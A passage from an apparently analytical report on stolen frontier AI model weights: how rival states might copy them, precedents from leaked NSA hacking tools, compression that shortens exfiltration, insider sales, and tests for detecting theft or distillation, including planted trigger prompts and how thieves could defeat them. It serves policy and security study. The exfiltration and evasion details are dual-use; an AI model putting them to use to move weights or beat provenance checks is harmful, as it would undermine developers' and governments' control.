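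These states also have cheaper ways to get AI help. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes spying, hacking and weapons work by people who used Claude before the company stopped them. Constantin's *Anthropic's Claude misuse report* (2026) links cases in that report to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen, though a link to a country need not mean its government was responsible. Apart from one case of distillation, none involved Anthropic's strongest class of models. An ordinary account or an open-weight model is evidently good enough for many purposes, so even fewer intelligence services would spend heavily on a copy stolen from the thief.

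The table would look different with another thief. If Russia stole the weights, China would be a highly skilled rival with a better chance than most of getting into Russian networks. But China's own companies have models close enough to the frontier that it would probably care more about learning what Russia had than about taking it.

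## How a second state could end up with a working copy

To take the weights from the thief state and use them, a rival intelligence service must learn where they are, reach the machines that hold them, get a usable copy out, and be able to run it. If the steps were independent and each had even odds, a service that tried would succeed one time in sixteen. The steps are linked, though, since a service that already has malware inside the right institute may find the weights and reach them at about the same time.

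A second state's intelligence service can find the weights without knowing they were stolen, as long as it knows that some site holds a model better than any it can download. Wide use makes the model's quality harder to hide, because thousands of officials will notice it. But few of them will know which building the model runs in, so a service that reads their email may still not find the cluster.

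How hard the machines are to reach depends a good deal on who else uses them. *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China's supercomputers* (Yee, CNN, April 2026) reports that a hacker was trying to sell more than 10 petabytes of data, apparently from the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin. Tom's Hardware describes the theft as unverified. If it happened, an outsider got into a state computing centre and removed 5,000 times as much data as a two-terabyte model contains. The centre serves over 6,000 clients, including defence agencies, so the case suggests that stolen weights would be at risk on a shared machine but reveals little about a sealed cluster.

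To get a working copy, the second state needs nearly the whole weight file and, if it is encrypted, the key. It can take the model's architecture from the thief state's software.

Running the copy is the easiest condition to meet if the second state wants the model only for a small team, because a few dozen chips are enough. The software may cause more trouble than the chips. If China is the thief, its engineers will probably have adapted the model to Huawei's chips, and a rival with Nvidia hardware would have to convert it back.

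### Two captured hacking tools

The best precedent for one state taking weights from another is the capture of hacking tools. Security companies have twice found Chinese hackers using tools that appear to come from the NSA, whose hackers the companies call the Equation Group. An unidentified group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published many of the Equation Group's tools between August 2016 and April 2017.

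Symantec's *Buckeye*, published in 2019, describes a hacking group of that name using a version of DoublePulsar, an Equation Group backdoor, against targets in Hong Kong and Belgium on 31 March 2016. The Shadow Brokers published DoublePulsar a year later. Buckeye's version also contained code for newer editions of Windows than the published one, so it probably came from a source other than that leak.

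Symantec does not know how Buckeye got the Equation Group tool. The evidence best fits the explanation that Buckeye recorded network traffic, perhaps during an Equation Group attack, and built its own version from what it found. Symantec considers it less likely that Buckeye got the tool from a poorly secured Equation Group server or a rogue insider. Buckeye never used the Equation Group's framework for managing its tools, which suggests that Buckeye obtained only a few of them.

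The tools may then have changed hands again. Buckeye's known activity stopped in mid-2017, but someone kept using the tools until at least September 2018. Buckeye may have passed them to an associated group, or it may have stayed active longer than Symantec supposed. Eric Chien, a security director at Symantec, told CBS News he was surprised that the hackers had used the tools for two years without anyone noticing.

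The second case gives stronger evidence that hackers had the original files. *The Story of Jian* (Itkin and Cohen, 2021) compares EpMe and Jian, two exploits for the same Windows flaw. The Equation Group had EpMe by 2013. APT31, a Chinese group, used Jian, which contains code dated October 2014. The two exploits arrange their data in memory almost identically and share arbitrary details, including a meaningless two-character string. Jian also has code for Windows 2000, which never had the flaw. The Equation Group had a reason to include that code, because EpMe shared parts with another exploit that did work on Windows 2000.

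Itkin and Cohen, who worked for the security company Check Point, conclude that APT31 had EpMe's actual files, in both 32-bit and 64-bit versions. They can only guess how it got them. APT31 may have captured the files when the Equation Group attacked a Chinese target or some other network that APT31 was watching, or it may have broken into the Equation Group's own infrastructure. Only this last possibility would resemble a rival breaking into a thief state's networks, and they have no evidence that favours it.

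In both cases, the tools leaked from the state that made them. If stolen weights leaked again, it would be more like the spread of Coruna, a kit of 23 iPhone exploits that had at least three users in 2025. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces it from a surveillance company's customer in February to suspected Russian spies, who hid it in Ukrainian websites that summer. By the end of the year, criminals in China were using it to steal cryptocurrency. Google's researchers don't know how it changed hands but suspect a second-hand market. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security company iVerify saw similarities between Coruna and earlier tools from developers linked to the US government. Google also found a second iPhone kit, DarkSword, spreading in a similar way from November 2025, with the same suspected Russian group among its users.

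### Where the comparison with weights fails

These cases show that secret files can pass between states and go unnoticed for years. But they are a poor guide to how often this would happen with weights, because hackers use an exploit by sending it to someone else's computer. Each Equation Group attack left a copy, or at least traces, where the victim or another spy could record it. Symantec's preferred explanation for Buckeye depends on this, as do two of the three explanations for Jian. But when someone uses a model, the weights stay on the cluster and only the answers leave. The main exception would be a small version of the model that the thief installed on drones or other field equipment, which an enemy could capture.

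| | Exploit | Weights of a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Small enough to email | Often a terabyte or more |
| Hardware needed | An ordinary computer | A cluster of AI chips |
| What leaves the owner's network in use | The exploit itself | The model's answers |
| What ends its value | A patch | Better models |
| Effect of public exposure | Often a patch within weeks | None on how well the copy works |

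One module of Coruna takes up 257 kilobytes. Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's successor to Kimi K3, has 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). At half a byte each, those parameters would fill about 1.5 terabytes, nearly six million times as much as the Coruna module.

Stolen weights are also more likely than exploits to stay useful after they are discovered. After Lockheed Martin's security staff caught Jian and reported it, Microsoft fixed the flaw in March 2017, and both Jian and EpMe stopped working on updated machines. Old exploits still work against people who don't update. Coruna worked only on iPhone software released up to December 2023, and criminals were still using it two years later. A model's developer has no similar way to disable stolen copies, so a second state could keep using its copy after the theft became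 public, until better models made it obsolete.

### How much protection size gives

The size of the weights may protect them less than it seems. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports that an intruder can make the files 16 to 100 times smaller by accepting a copy that is useless until it has had further training, which a company running a service cannot do. In the paper's model of a theft, this shortens the transfer from months to days.

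Compression would greatly weaken the protection a thief state gets from a narrow line. A two-terabyte file that would take eight years to send over a line for a hundred users would take six months if compressed to a sixteenth of its size, and one month if compressed to a hundredth. Brown and colleagues assume that defenders have a 0.1 per cent chance of noticing the intruder on any given day. At that rate, an eight-year transfer would have about a 5 per cent chance of escaping notice, and a six-month transfer about 83 per cent. The assumption favours the intruder, because a transfer that filled the whole line would be conspicuous. They acknowledge that their model ignores how more activity raises the risk of discovery.

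The experimental evidence is also weaker than the headline figures suggest. Compressing a 1.5-billion-parameter model roughly 16-fold and then retraining it lowered its score on a general-knowledge test only from 56.5 to 54.9 per cent. Compressing a 7-billion-parameter model about 11-fold lowered its score from 70.5 to 48.5 per cent, on a test where guessing scores about 25. The larger model had only a twentieth as much retraining, so it might have recovered further with more. The most extreme figures come from measuring how closely a bigger model's compressed weights matched the originals, without fully testing what the model could still do.

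These ratios also assume weights stored at two bytes each. Moonshot already stores most of Kimi K3 at about half a byte per weight, so the paper's 16-fold compression would shrink those files only about fourfold. A rival would then have to retrain the model, which takes more hardware than running it. File size therefore remains an obstacle over a low-bandwidth connection, but the thief state shouldn't count on it for years of protection.

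### Routes that need no break-in

Someone who can carry a disk out of the building is not limited by network bandwidth. An insider with access to the files also meets the first three conditions.

Peter Williams, a general manager at a US defence contractor, sold secrets this way. According to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, he stole eight components of hacking tools over three years and sold them to a Russian broker whose customers include the Russian government. His contracts were for up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, with further payments for follow-on support. A buyer of weights would want this support even more, since an engineer who had run the model could explain how to get it working. If Banerjee is right that a state might pay $100 million for a frontier model, an insider at the thief's laboratory could ask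 for far more than Williams did.

Rivals can also look for insiders at the original developer. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers called for tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information after an alleged attempt to make recordings at the company. A defector from the thief state can describe the programme without bringing any files, so a defection is more likely to reveal the theft than to give another state a working model.

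The thief could also sell or give the weights to another government. Banerjee assumes that only countries in the race to build advanced AI would buy them, and those are mostly the countries a thief would least like to help. An ally without a strong AI industry might ask for them as a favour. The thief would do better to offer the ally an account it can cancel, since it couldn't take back the files. But an ally that refuses to send its secrets through another country's data centre may insist on its own copy. The weights would then be only as safe as that ally's networks, and the ally could pass them on.

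Deliberate release would give every state a copy at once. Banerjee thinks a government is unlikely to do this, since it would suffer diplomatically for revealing that it had stolen an American model. It would also lose its advantage over everyone else. He finds it easier to imagine activists publishing a model because they believe in openness, though he thinks they are unlikely to get hold of one. People with stolen secrets do sometimes publish them. The Shadow Brokers first offered their files to the highest bidder, then released the last large batch in April 2017. A month later, the WannaCry ransomware used one of the published exploits to spread around the world. Even if a thief state kept its own copy secret, someone who took a copy from it might publish the model online.

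A model derived from the stolen one can leak too, whether it is a full-sized fine-tuned version or a distilled one. Distilled versions can spread further, because a Chinese host company could train its products on the stolen model's answers and then publish the products' weights, as Moonshot does with its own models. Any state could then download a model with some of the stolen model's ability. According to IBTimes UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms* (2026), US agencies named six Chinese companies they accuse of distillation and alleged that the Chinese government may have known. If the accusation is right, a host company would hardly hesitate to train on the answers of a stolen model running on its own machines.

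This is probably the most likely route, and it gives the second state the least. Brown and colleagues note that models trained on another model's answers usually perform much worse than the original. The second state would get part of the stolen model's ability, at the same time as everyone else, and might never learn where that ability came from.

### What a second copy is worth

A copy of a frontier model is worth only as much as it adds to what a state can download for free. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open-weight models trail the best closed models available to the public. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model comes out.

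Other measures give a longer gap. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months between January and May 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong forum post analyzing 17 benchmarks, puts the gap at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The private figure may be the better guide to real ability, because developers can't train models on questions they haven't seen.

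The second state also loses time while both thefts take place. Suppose the thief takes a model on the day of its release and needs a month to get it running, and the second state needs three more months to find and copy it. By Raschka's measure, the second state could by then download an equally good model, so the operation would gain it nothing. If the LessWrong figures for private tests are closer to the truth, it would still have an advantage of four to six months. After a year, hardly any advantage would remain. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year.

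An unreleased model can be worth much more. All these measures count from a closed model's public release, and Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Stealing a model six months before its release adds six months to the gap. A rival that copies it three months after the theft may still have a model that no one else but the developer and the thief state can use. If the model also speeds up AI research, the rival can use it in those months to build its own successor, and will keep some of the benefit after the copy is out of date.

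A model that its developer restricts because of a dangerous ability is another exception. A foreign service could not just open an account for Mythos Preview, for example. Open-weight models also seem to be further behind in hacking than in general. Britain's AI Security Institute puts that gap at four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's estimate, from October 2026, is six to seven months.

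Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that open models have made such restrictions largely pointless. Epoch AI has found some support for this. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, wrote working attacks on the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that developers had published but users had not yet received. But a published fix shows where the flaw is, so the test was easier than finding unknown flaws, and a service that specialises in hacking would still value a six-month lead. It would have to get the weights quickly, because taking four months would use up most of that lead.

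A second copy could also be useful against the thief state, however old the model is. If the thief relies on the stolen model for hacking or weapons research, a rival with the same weights could look for ways to mislead the model, and a copy of the thief's fine-tuned version might reveal what the thief had trained it to do. Even the United States, which doesn't need the model's abilities, might want a copy for this purpose as long as the thief kept using the model.

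## How onlookers could learn of the theft, and whether they would say so

A rival intelligence service may be able to learn that a frontier model is stolen from a 64-character code, without moving the roughly two terabytes needed to copy the model out of the thief state. Engineers often check large files with a hash, a short code, most commonly 64 characters long, that is calculated from the whole file and changes completely if anyone alters a single bit. Suppose the original developer has given its government the hashes of its weight files. If the government's hackers find the same hashes in a list of files on another state's server, that state almost certainly has an exact copy.

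Detection is also easier because year-old evidence can still be useful, whereas a year-old copy of a model has lost most of its value. But an onlooker has to establish both that somebody stole the weights and that a particular state holds them, and much of the likely evidence supports only one of these claims.

### Five kinds of evidence

The best evidence would come from seeing the thief's files. If a file's hash matches that of the developer's weights, the match proves the theft, and the place where the onlooker found the file points to the holder. The hashes will no longer match if engineers compress the weights or convert them for other chips, but conversion usually leaves the model's dimensions unchanged. A short settings file normally lists the number of layers, the width of each and the size of the vocabulary. If the developer has never published those numbers, finding all of them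 on a foreign server would be hard to explain innocently, although a leaked design document could account for it.

A file name is much weaker evidence. A folder named after an American model may well contain the model's answers, which a laboratory collected for distillation, rather than its weights. Someone could also have planted the folder to cause a quarrel, as the intruder in the Crouching Yeti case seems to have tried to blame China.

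Intercepted communications show what the speakers believe. An engineer might complain that "the American model" runs badly on Huawei's chips, or an officer might ask a laboratory whether it has finished with the files he brought. Such talk can reveal the theft and identify the thief, but it is easy to misread. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a public advisory, describes staff at the Chinese company MiniMax using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for their own software work. An eavesdropper who heard them say they had Claude running could have wrongly concluded that they had its weights, when they only had an account. Contractors also exaggerate to win business, and a state that suspects its communications are tapped can plant false information in them.

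A human source can explain what the files are, who took them and who uses them. Vetrov did this for an entire programme of theft. But informants may repeat rumours or invent things. An Iraqi informant known as Curveball told German intelligence about mobile biological weapons laboratories that did not exist, and the US government used his story to argue for war in 2003. A source inside a laboratory is easier to check, because handlers can ask for a file listing or for the model's answers to particular questions.

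A model's answers to an onlooker's questions are a fourth kind of evidence. They can show that the model resembles the stolen one, sometimes very strongly, but the resemblance may come from distillation or similar training data. They also don't reveal who is running the model if the onlooker reaches it through an anonymous account.

The weakest evidence is a sudden improvement that nobody can account for. State hackers who used to find a few new software flaws a year might start finding dozens. Theft would explain it, but so would a new open-weight model, good engineering or paid access through a middleman. Outsiders have already struggled to explain one such surprise, DeepSeek's R1 model, which became famous in early 2025 partly for its reported training cost of $5.6 million. When R1 came out, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek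 had distilled OpenAI's models, according to Just Security. He could not have determined from the surprise alone whether the cause was distillation, stolen weights or better engineering.

Chip use reveals little about a thief that only runs the model. Satellite photographs of a data centre cannot show whether its chips are running a stolen model or a free one, and 3,200 chips would hardly stand out in China. The lack of a training run might reveal more. If a state had a frontier model but showed no sign of the long, expensive training needed to produce one, an onlooker would have good reason to look for other evidence.

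### Comparing weights

Researchers have developed several tests of whether one model descends from another, mostly to help developers enforce their licences. The most reliable tests compare the models' weights, which start as random numbers and keep some trace of those starting values after training.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for whether one model descends from another. The order of the thousands of units in each layer of a model is arbitrary, because swapping two units along with their connections leaves the model's answers unchanged. The test pairs the units of one model with the most similar units of the other. If one model descends from the other, the first unit tends to pair with the first, the second with the second, and so on, whereas models that started from different random numbers produce pairs in random order. The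 test gives a p-value, the probability of finding at least this much order if the models were unrelated.

Researchers tried the test on 21 public models that share the design of Meta's Llama 2. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and the test correctly identified all 69. One of the models had been trained further on 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount Meta used for the original.

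A thief could defeat this test by shuffling the units, so Zhu and colleagues designed a second test that realigns them first. It doesn't give exact p-values, but its scores were spread roughly evenly for 141 unrelated pairs and were almost zero for every related pair, even when the researchers retrained entire layers from scratch. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) takes a similar approach, using traces of the random starting point, and tests it on models fine-tuned on 5 million to 500 billion tokens. It also finds that some competing methods mostly detect similar training text rather than common descent.

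Weight comparisons have led to one public accusation. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) reports an average correlation of 0.927 between statistical patterns in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and those of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B. It concludes that Huawei appears to have built its model from Alibaba's. Huawei said it had developed the model independently. Outsiders could make the comparison only because both companies had published their weights.

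If the stolen model is on a closed cluster, an onlooker would first have to get some of the weights out, but not necessarily all of them, because the tests by Zhu and colleagues can compare individual layers. If a two-terabyte model has a hundred layers of equal size, each layer is 20 GB, and an onlooker who obtained one could ask the developer to compare it with the original. Even the most demanding test therefore needs only about a hundredth of the data in a working copy.

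### Comparing answers

An onlooker who can only send questions to the suspect model has to work from its answers. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) choose 40 multiple-choice questions from a pool of 3,000. They look for questions that the original model gets wrong with high confidence, whatever the order of the options, and that an unrelated model tends to answer differently. A model descended from the original is likely to make the same unusual mistakes.

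Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 56 public models with up to 14 billion parameters, making 770 comparisons, 98 of them between related models. At a threshold that would falsely flag 1 per cent of unrelated pairs, the method identified 87.8 per cent of the related pairs. Four older methods identified between 7 and 19 per cent. The related models included fine-tuned, compressed, merged and distilled versions, so the method works well despite ordinary changes. But nobody in the experiment was trying to hide where a model came from, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knew the source of the questions could train a model to answer them differently.

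The false alarms matter more than the 1 per cent figure suggests. Suppose an onlooker believes that one suspect model in a hundred really is a relative of the original. After a positive result, the probability is

0.878 × 0.01 / (0.878 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 0.47.

The result would justify further investigation but not an accusation. Zhang and colleagues warn against accusing anyone based on the scores alone.

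The test includes each question four times, with the options in a different order each time, so the model must give 160 answers. A rival with a stolen password could collect them in a few minutes, but 160 exam questions from a naval analyst's account might look odd in the logs.

### Recognising a model from its text

An eavesdropper would prefer a test that works on text the model has already written. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes one based on the order of the training data. Models retain data from late in training slightly better than data from early in training. Developers shuffle their data, so the order is random, and an unrelated model should show no trace of that order.

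The easier version of the test, which requires access to the suspect model, measures whether that model gives higher probabilities to examples from later in the original's training. The researchers tried it on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo, and the p-value was around one in a hundred million or lower for all but six.

To run the test on text alone, they repeated the last part of the original model's training several times with the data in a different order. They then checked whether the original gave the suspect text a higher probability than the retrained versions did. With very small models, 320 tokens, or about half a page, were enough for a p-value below one in a thousand. With a model of 7 billion parameters, 640 tokens gave a median p-value of 0.0014, but a quarter of the trials gave 0.06 or more. In the small-model experiments, the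 test lost its power once the model was fine-tuned on 1 per cent as many documents as its original training data contained.

Another version avoids the retraining by looking for phrases that match the training data. Even with an unaltered model, it needed 1.28 million tokens to bring the typical p-value down to 0.025. A tap on a busy ministry's line could collect that much text in a day or so, but the test would need more if the thief had fine-tuned the model heavily, because further training weakened it too.

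Both versions need the developer's training records, and the more sensitive one also needs a lot of computing power. The US government could ask an American developer for help with either, but Russia could not, so Russia might read the stolen model's answers for months without being able to prove where the model came from.

### Planted triggers

A developer can prepare for a theft by teaching its model a fixed reply to secret prompts. If the developer later suspects that someone is running a stolen copy, it can send one of the prompts and check for the reply. *DNF* (2026), which proposes one such method, uses the reply "I AM A LIVE". In its tests, between 90 and 100 per cent of the secret prompts produced that reply before anyone altered the models.

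A single correct reply would be strong evidence, because an unrelated model would not be expected to produce it. Neither would a distilled model, unless the distiller had happened to send the secret prompt to the original. However, fine-tuning can overwrite the planted reply, and *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, describes surviving fine-tuning as a central challenge. *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) considers a thief who fine-tunes or compresses the model and also filters out strange-looking prompts.

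It assumes, though, that the thief lets outsiders use the model. If a state never offers the model to the public, the developer cannot enter the prompt itself. An informant or someone using a stolen account would have to enter it, and the developer would have to trust an intelligence service with the secret. The table lists what each test requires.

| Test | Needed from the suspect model | Needed from the developer | Can it tell theft from distillation? |
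|---|---|---|---|
| File hashes | A list of hashes | Hashes of its own files | Yes |
| Comparing weights | Some of the weights | The original weights | Yes |
| Comparing answers | About 160 answers | Access to the original model | Not reliably |
| Training order, by query | Probabilities or answers for many training examples | Training records | Uncertain |
| Training order, from text | Half a page to more than a million words | Training records, sometimes retraining | Uncertain |
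| Planted trigger | One or a few answers | The secret prompt and reply | Usually |

If the model is hidden, only the test on text could work without access to the thief's systems, and the onlooker would still need to read the traffic.

### Stolen or distilled?

Distillation is so common that a resemblance between two models is weak evidence that weights were stolen. According to Lawfare, Anthropic said in February 2026 that Chinese laboratories had generated 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and Google reported an attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini. If a Chinese model sounds like Claude, distillation is a far more likely explanation than a break-in. The resemblance may also be unintentional, since the web now contains a lot of AI-written text.

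Comparing weights distinguishes a stolen copy from a distilled model, because a distilled model has its own random starting point. Zhu and colleagues deliberately count such a model as independent of its teacher. Comparing answers cannot reliably make this distinction. *TokenPrint* (2026) compares 32 models on 250 factual questions and finds that the similarity of their answers matches known relationships between them, but it warns that outputs cannot reliably establish a model's exact origin.

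Onlookers could instead try to prove distillation, which would make theft unnecessary as an explanation. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare a suspect model with an earlier version of itself to see which model's outputs the newer version has moved towards. They identified the right teacher among ten candidates for all seven real-world models they tested. In a separate experiment, a clear signal appeared after the student had trained on only 32 of the teacher's answers.

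The method has serious limits. When the researchers used only the teacher's final answers, without the reasoning that led to them, accuracy for the real-world models fell to zero. Companies with closed models often hide that reasoning or publish only a summary. The method also can't reliably show whether distillation took place at all. When the true teacher was not among the candidates, and the researchers had set their threshold without any examples from that teacher, they wrongly identified another model as the teacher in 5 of 19 cases. Even a correct result would not clear a state suspected of theft, since it could steal one model and distil another.

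Theft would look more likely if the developer's records showed that nobody in China had sent enough queries to explain the resemblance. But Martindale (2026) points out in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that companies can also buy other people's conversations with a model, which is harder to stop. A laboratory that trained on those conversations would not appear in the developer's records.

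A close match would be much stronger evidence of theft if the original model were unreleased, because only a few testers outside the company could have queried it. The evidence weakens once the developer releases the model or a close relative, because the suspect model could then have been distilled from it. An onlooker therefore benefits from testing the suspect early.

News reports can further blur the distinction between distilling a model and stealing its weights. In April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, accused mainly Chinese groups of distilling American models in a memo. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) relays his concern that the resulting models appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US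 AI technology* (2026) described the same campaigns as "cracking into" US networks to extract models. A reader could easily conclude that China already had the weights, which the memo did not claim.

### The advisory of September 2026

The NSA, the FBI and CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, made the most detailed public accusation in an advisory on 8 September 2026. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. The agencies also alleged that the companies hid their requests by spreading them across accounts, cloud providers and resellers, and saved money by sharing premium subscriptions among their developers.

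The agencies accuse the companies of misusing access to models and do not allege that the companies took any weights. Government awareness of the practice also does not show that the government directed it. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* describes the practice as tacitly encouraged by Beijing but not directed by it.

The agencies do not disclose how they know. American companies' logs could supply much of the detail, such as which accounts sent which requests. But the advisory also links particular American models to the training of particular Chinese ones, and logs can't show how the answers were used. The agencies may have inferred those links from the timing and content of the requests, or they may have had a source inside the Chinese companies.

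Some of the advisory's dates are hard to reconcile. It says DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and at least eight of the twelve models came out later, including Claude 3.7 in February 2025, Grok 4 in July and GPT-5 in August. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September 2025, which is hard to call mid-2025. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of R1 and V3 that DeepSeek released during 2025, but the section on DeepSeek does not say so and describes R1 simply as "released in early 2025".

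The claim about Moonshot is easier to reconcile with the release dates, though only just. The agencies say that the company used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Kimi K3 came out in July. That was too little time to train a model of that size from scratch, but enough to use Fable 5's answers in the last stages of training. CyberScoop reports that Kratsios accused Moonshot in June of distilling Fable 5. If so, he made the accusation before outsiders could test Kimi K3, so it presumably rested on records of requests to Fable 5 or on intelligence.

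These problems show why outsiders would struggle to assess a similar announcement about stolen weights. The accusation could still be true, since a list compiled from several agencies' and companies' records could easily mix up versions of a model. In a theft case too, the agencies could be right about the main point, wrong about some details and unwilling to publish the evidence that would settle the matter.

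China rejected the advisory the next day. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (ABC News, 2026) quotes foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning, who credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength". The ministry urged the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears". DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to requests for comment. *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026) notes that the reply did not address the claims about individual companies or the account of how they routed their requests. Later that month, according to Martindale, China warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models.

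The denial is hardly evidence either way, since Beijing would probably have issued it whether or not the accusation was true. A state accused of stealing weights could likewise deny it, or suggest that one of its companies had merely distilled the model. Distillation would be a convenient cover story, because many people already believe that Chinese companies do it.

### Watching and warning

An intelligence service that discovers a theft may tell nobody. As long as the thief suspects nothing, the service can learn what the model is used for, who works with it and what the thief plans to steal next. The Americans could use the Farewell documents against Line X only because the KGB did not yet know the Americans had them. A service is more tempted to stay silent about weights than about most stolen secrets, because a warning cannot undo the theft.

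A warning can still help the developer fix the weakness that allowed the theft before someone takes the next model. In two cases from the last decade, allies gave the United States this kind of warning after breaking into Russian networks.

In 2014, the Dutch intelligence service AIVD got into the network of Cozy Bear, a Russian hacking group that worked from a university building near Red Square. The Dutch could also see who came in through a hacked security camera. That November, they warned the Americans about an attack on the State Department and helped them fight it. The newspaper *de Volkskrant* and the television programme *Nieuwsuur* revealed the operation in January 2018. According to *de Volkskrant*, the Dutch were unhappy that American officials had told reporters about an ally's help, and they became more careful about what they shared.

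Israeli hackers broke into Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus company, at about the same time. *The New York Times* reported in October 2017 that the Israelis had watched Russian government hackers use the company's software to search computers around the world for American secrets. Israel told the United States, which in September 2017 ordered its civilian agencies to remove the software. Kaspersky denied helping the Russian government spy.

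In both cases, a third country's intelligence service found the evidence. Washington could learn of a theft of American weights in the same way, from an ally that had been spying on China for its own reasons. But the countries that found the evidence in these cases had close ties with the United States and something to gain from its gratitude. A Russian or Indian service that found the weights might prefer to copy them and say nothing.

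The US government would also have to decide whether to tell the developer. It could share the warning with a few cleared employees, but the company could hardly fix its security without involving others, and a sudden change might alert the thief. The developer also has reason to keep quiet, because customers and investors would not welcome the news. It may not be legally required to disclose the theft. California's frontier AI law requires developers to report a theft of weights to the state only if it leads to death or injury.

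### Going public

A government might announce the theft to justify sanctions, persuade allies to restrict exports, or push developers to improve their security. The distillation advisory had similar aims. It asked American companies to look for suspicious accounts, share what they found, and subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers.

Announcing a theft of weights would do the government more harm. The thief would search for the source of the information, and could find it if only a few people had known what the government revealed. Allies and journalists would ask for proof, and the most convincing proof, such as a file listing from the thief's own server, would also do the most damage to the source. The government would also have to admit that an American company had lost one of the country's most valuable technologies.

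Publicity could also make onward leakage more likely. If Washington announced that a Chinese laboratory was running a stolen model, it would tell Russia and everyone else where to look for a copy. A government that wanted to limit the damage might therefore warn its allies in private and let the public believe nothing had happened.

### Sabotage

An onlooker could also try to stop the thief from using the model. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect that if one state made an aggressive attempt to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, a situation they call "mutual assured AI malfunction". The rivals might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, and could eventually bomb data centres. The threat is supposed to deter states from trying.

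Their argument concerns races to build far more powerful AI, so it applies to stolen weights only if the theft helps a state try to build such AI. Even then, critics doubt that the threat would work. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that intelligence services could miss a real breakthrough or attack because of a false alarm. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (RAND, 2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr question the comparison with nuclear deterrence and worry about escalation.

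Detecting a theft would remove some of the uncertainty that concerns Arnold, because the onlooker would know which model the rival had and roughly what that model could do. But stolen weights make a poor target for sabotage. A training run occupies a huge cluster for months, whereas a stolen model can run on a few dozen chips. If an attack destroys those chips, the thief can load the model from a backup disk in another building. Sabotage would do more harm to a state that was using the stolen model to train a successor, since training one would require a large cluster.

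A subtler saboteur might leave the cluster running and tamper with the model so that it gave bad advice on certain subjects. The saboteur would need to be able to change files on the thief's machines, and the thief could discover the changes by comparing the files' hashes with those of its backup. If it did, it would know that someone had got in, and the saboteur would probably no longer be able to observe the programme.

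### Who knows, and when

How long a theft stays secret after someone discovers it depends largely on how they found out. The US agencies could publish their distillation claims within months of some of the alleged activity, probably in part because American companies had records of it. Evidence from inside a foreign network tends to stay secret much longer. A newspaper reported the Dutch warning more than three years after it was given, and the Israeli operation took about as long to become public. A leak revealed the NSA's knowledge of the F-35 theft.

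Any of these delays could last indefinitely. The Dutch and Israeli stories became public only because people talked to reporters. If a small group had discovered a theft of frontier weights in 2025 or 2026 and kept quiet, the public record in December 2026 could look exactly as it does now. The thief would know little more than the public about whether anyone had noticed. It could take the silence as a sign that its security was good while another service was still reading its files.

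## A worked estimate of leakage and detection

A thief state that runs a stolen model at thirty sites gives a rival service more openings than one that runs it in a single building. A short calculation can roughly estimate the difference, but every input is an assumption. Nobody can count how often rivals copy stolen weights, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed theft, and the known cases of intelligence services stealing from each other don't provide a success rate. The results can therefore rank the thief's options and show which unknowns matter most, but they can't establish the real probability of a leak.

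### The formula and three cases

The calculation uses three inputs:

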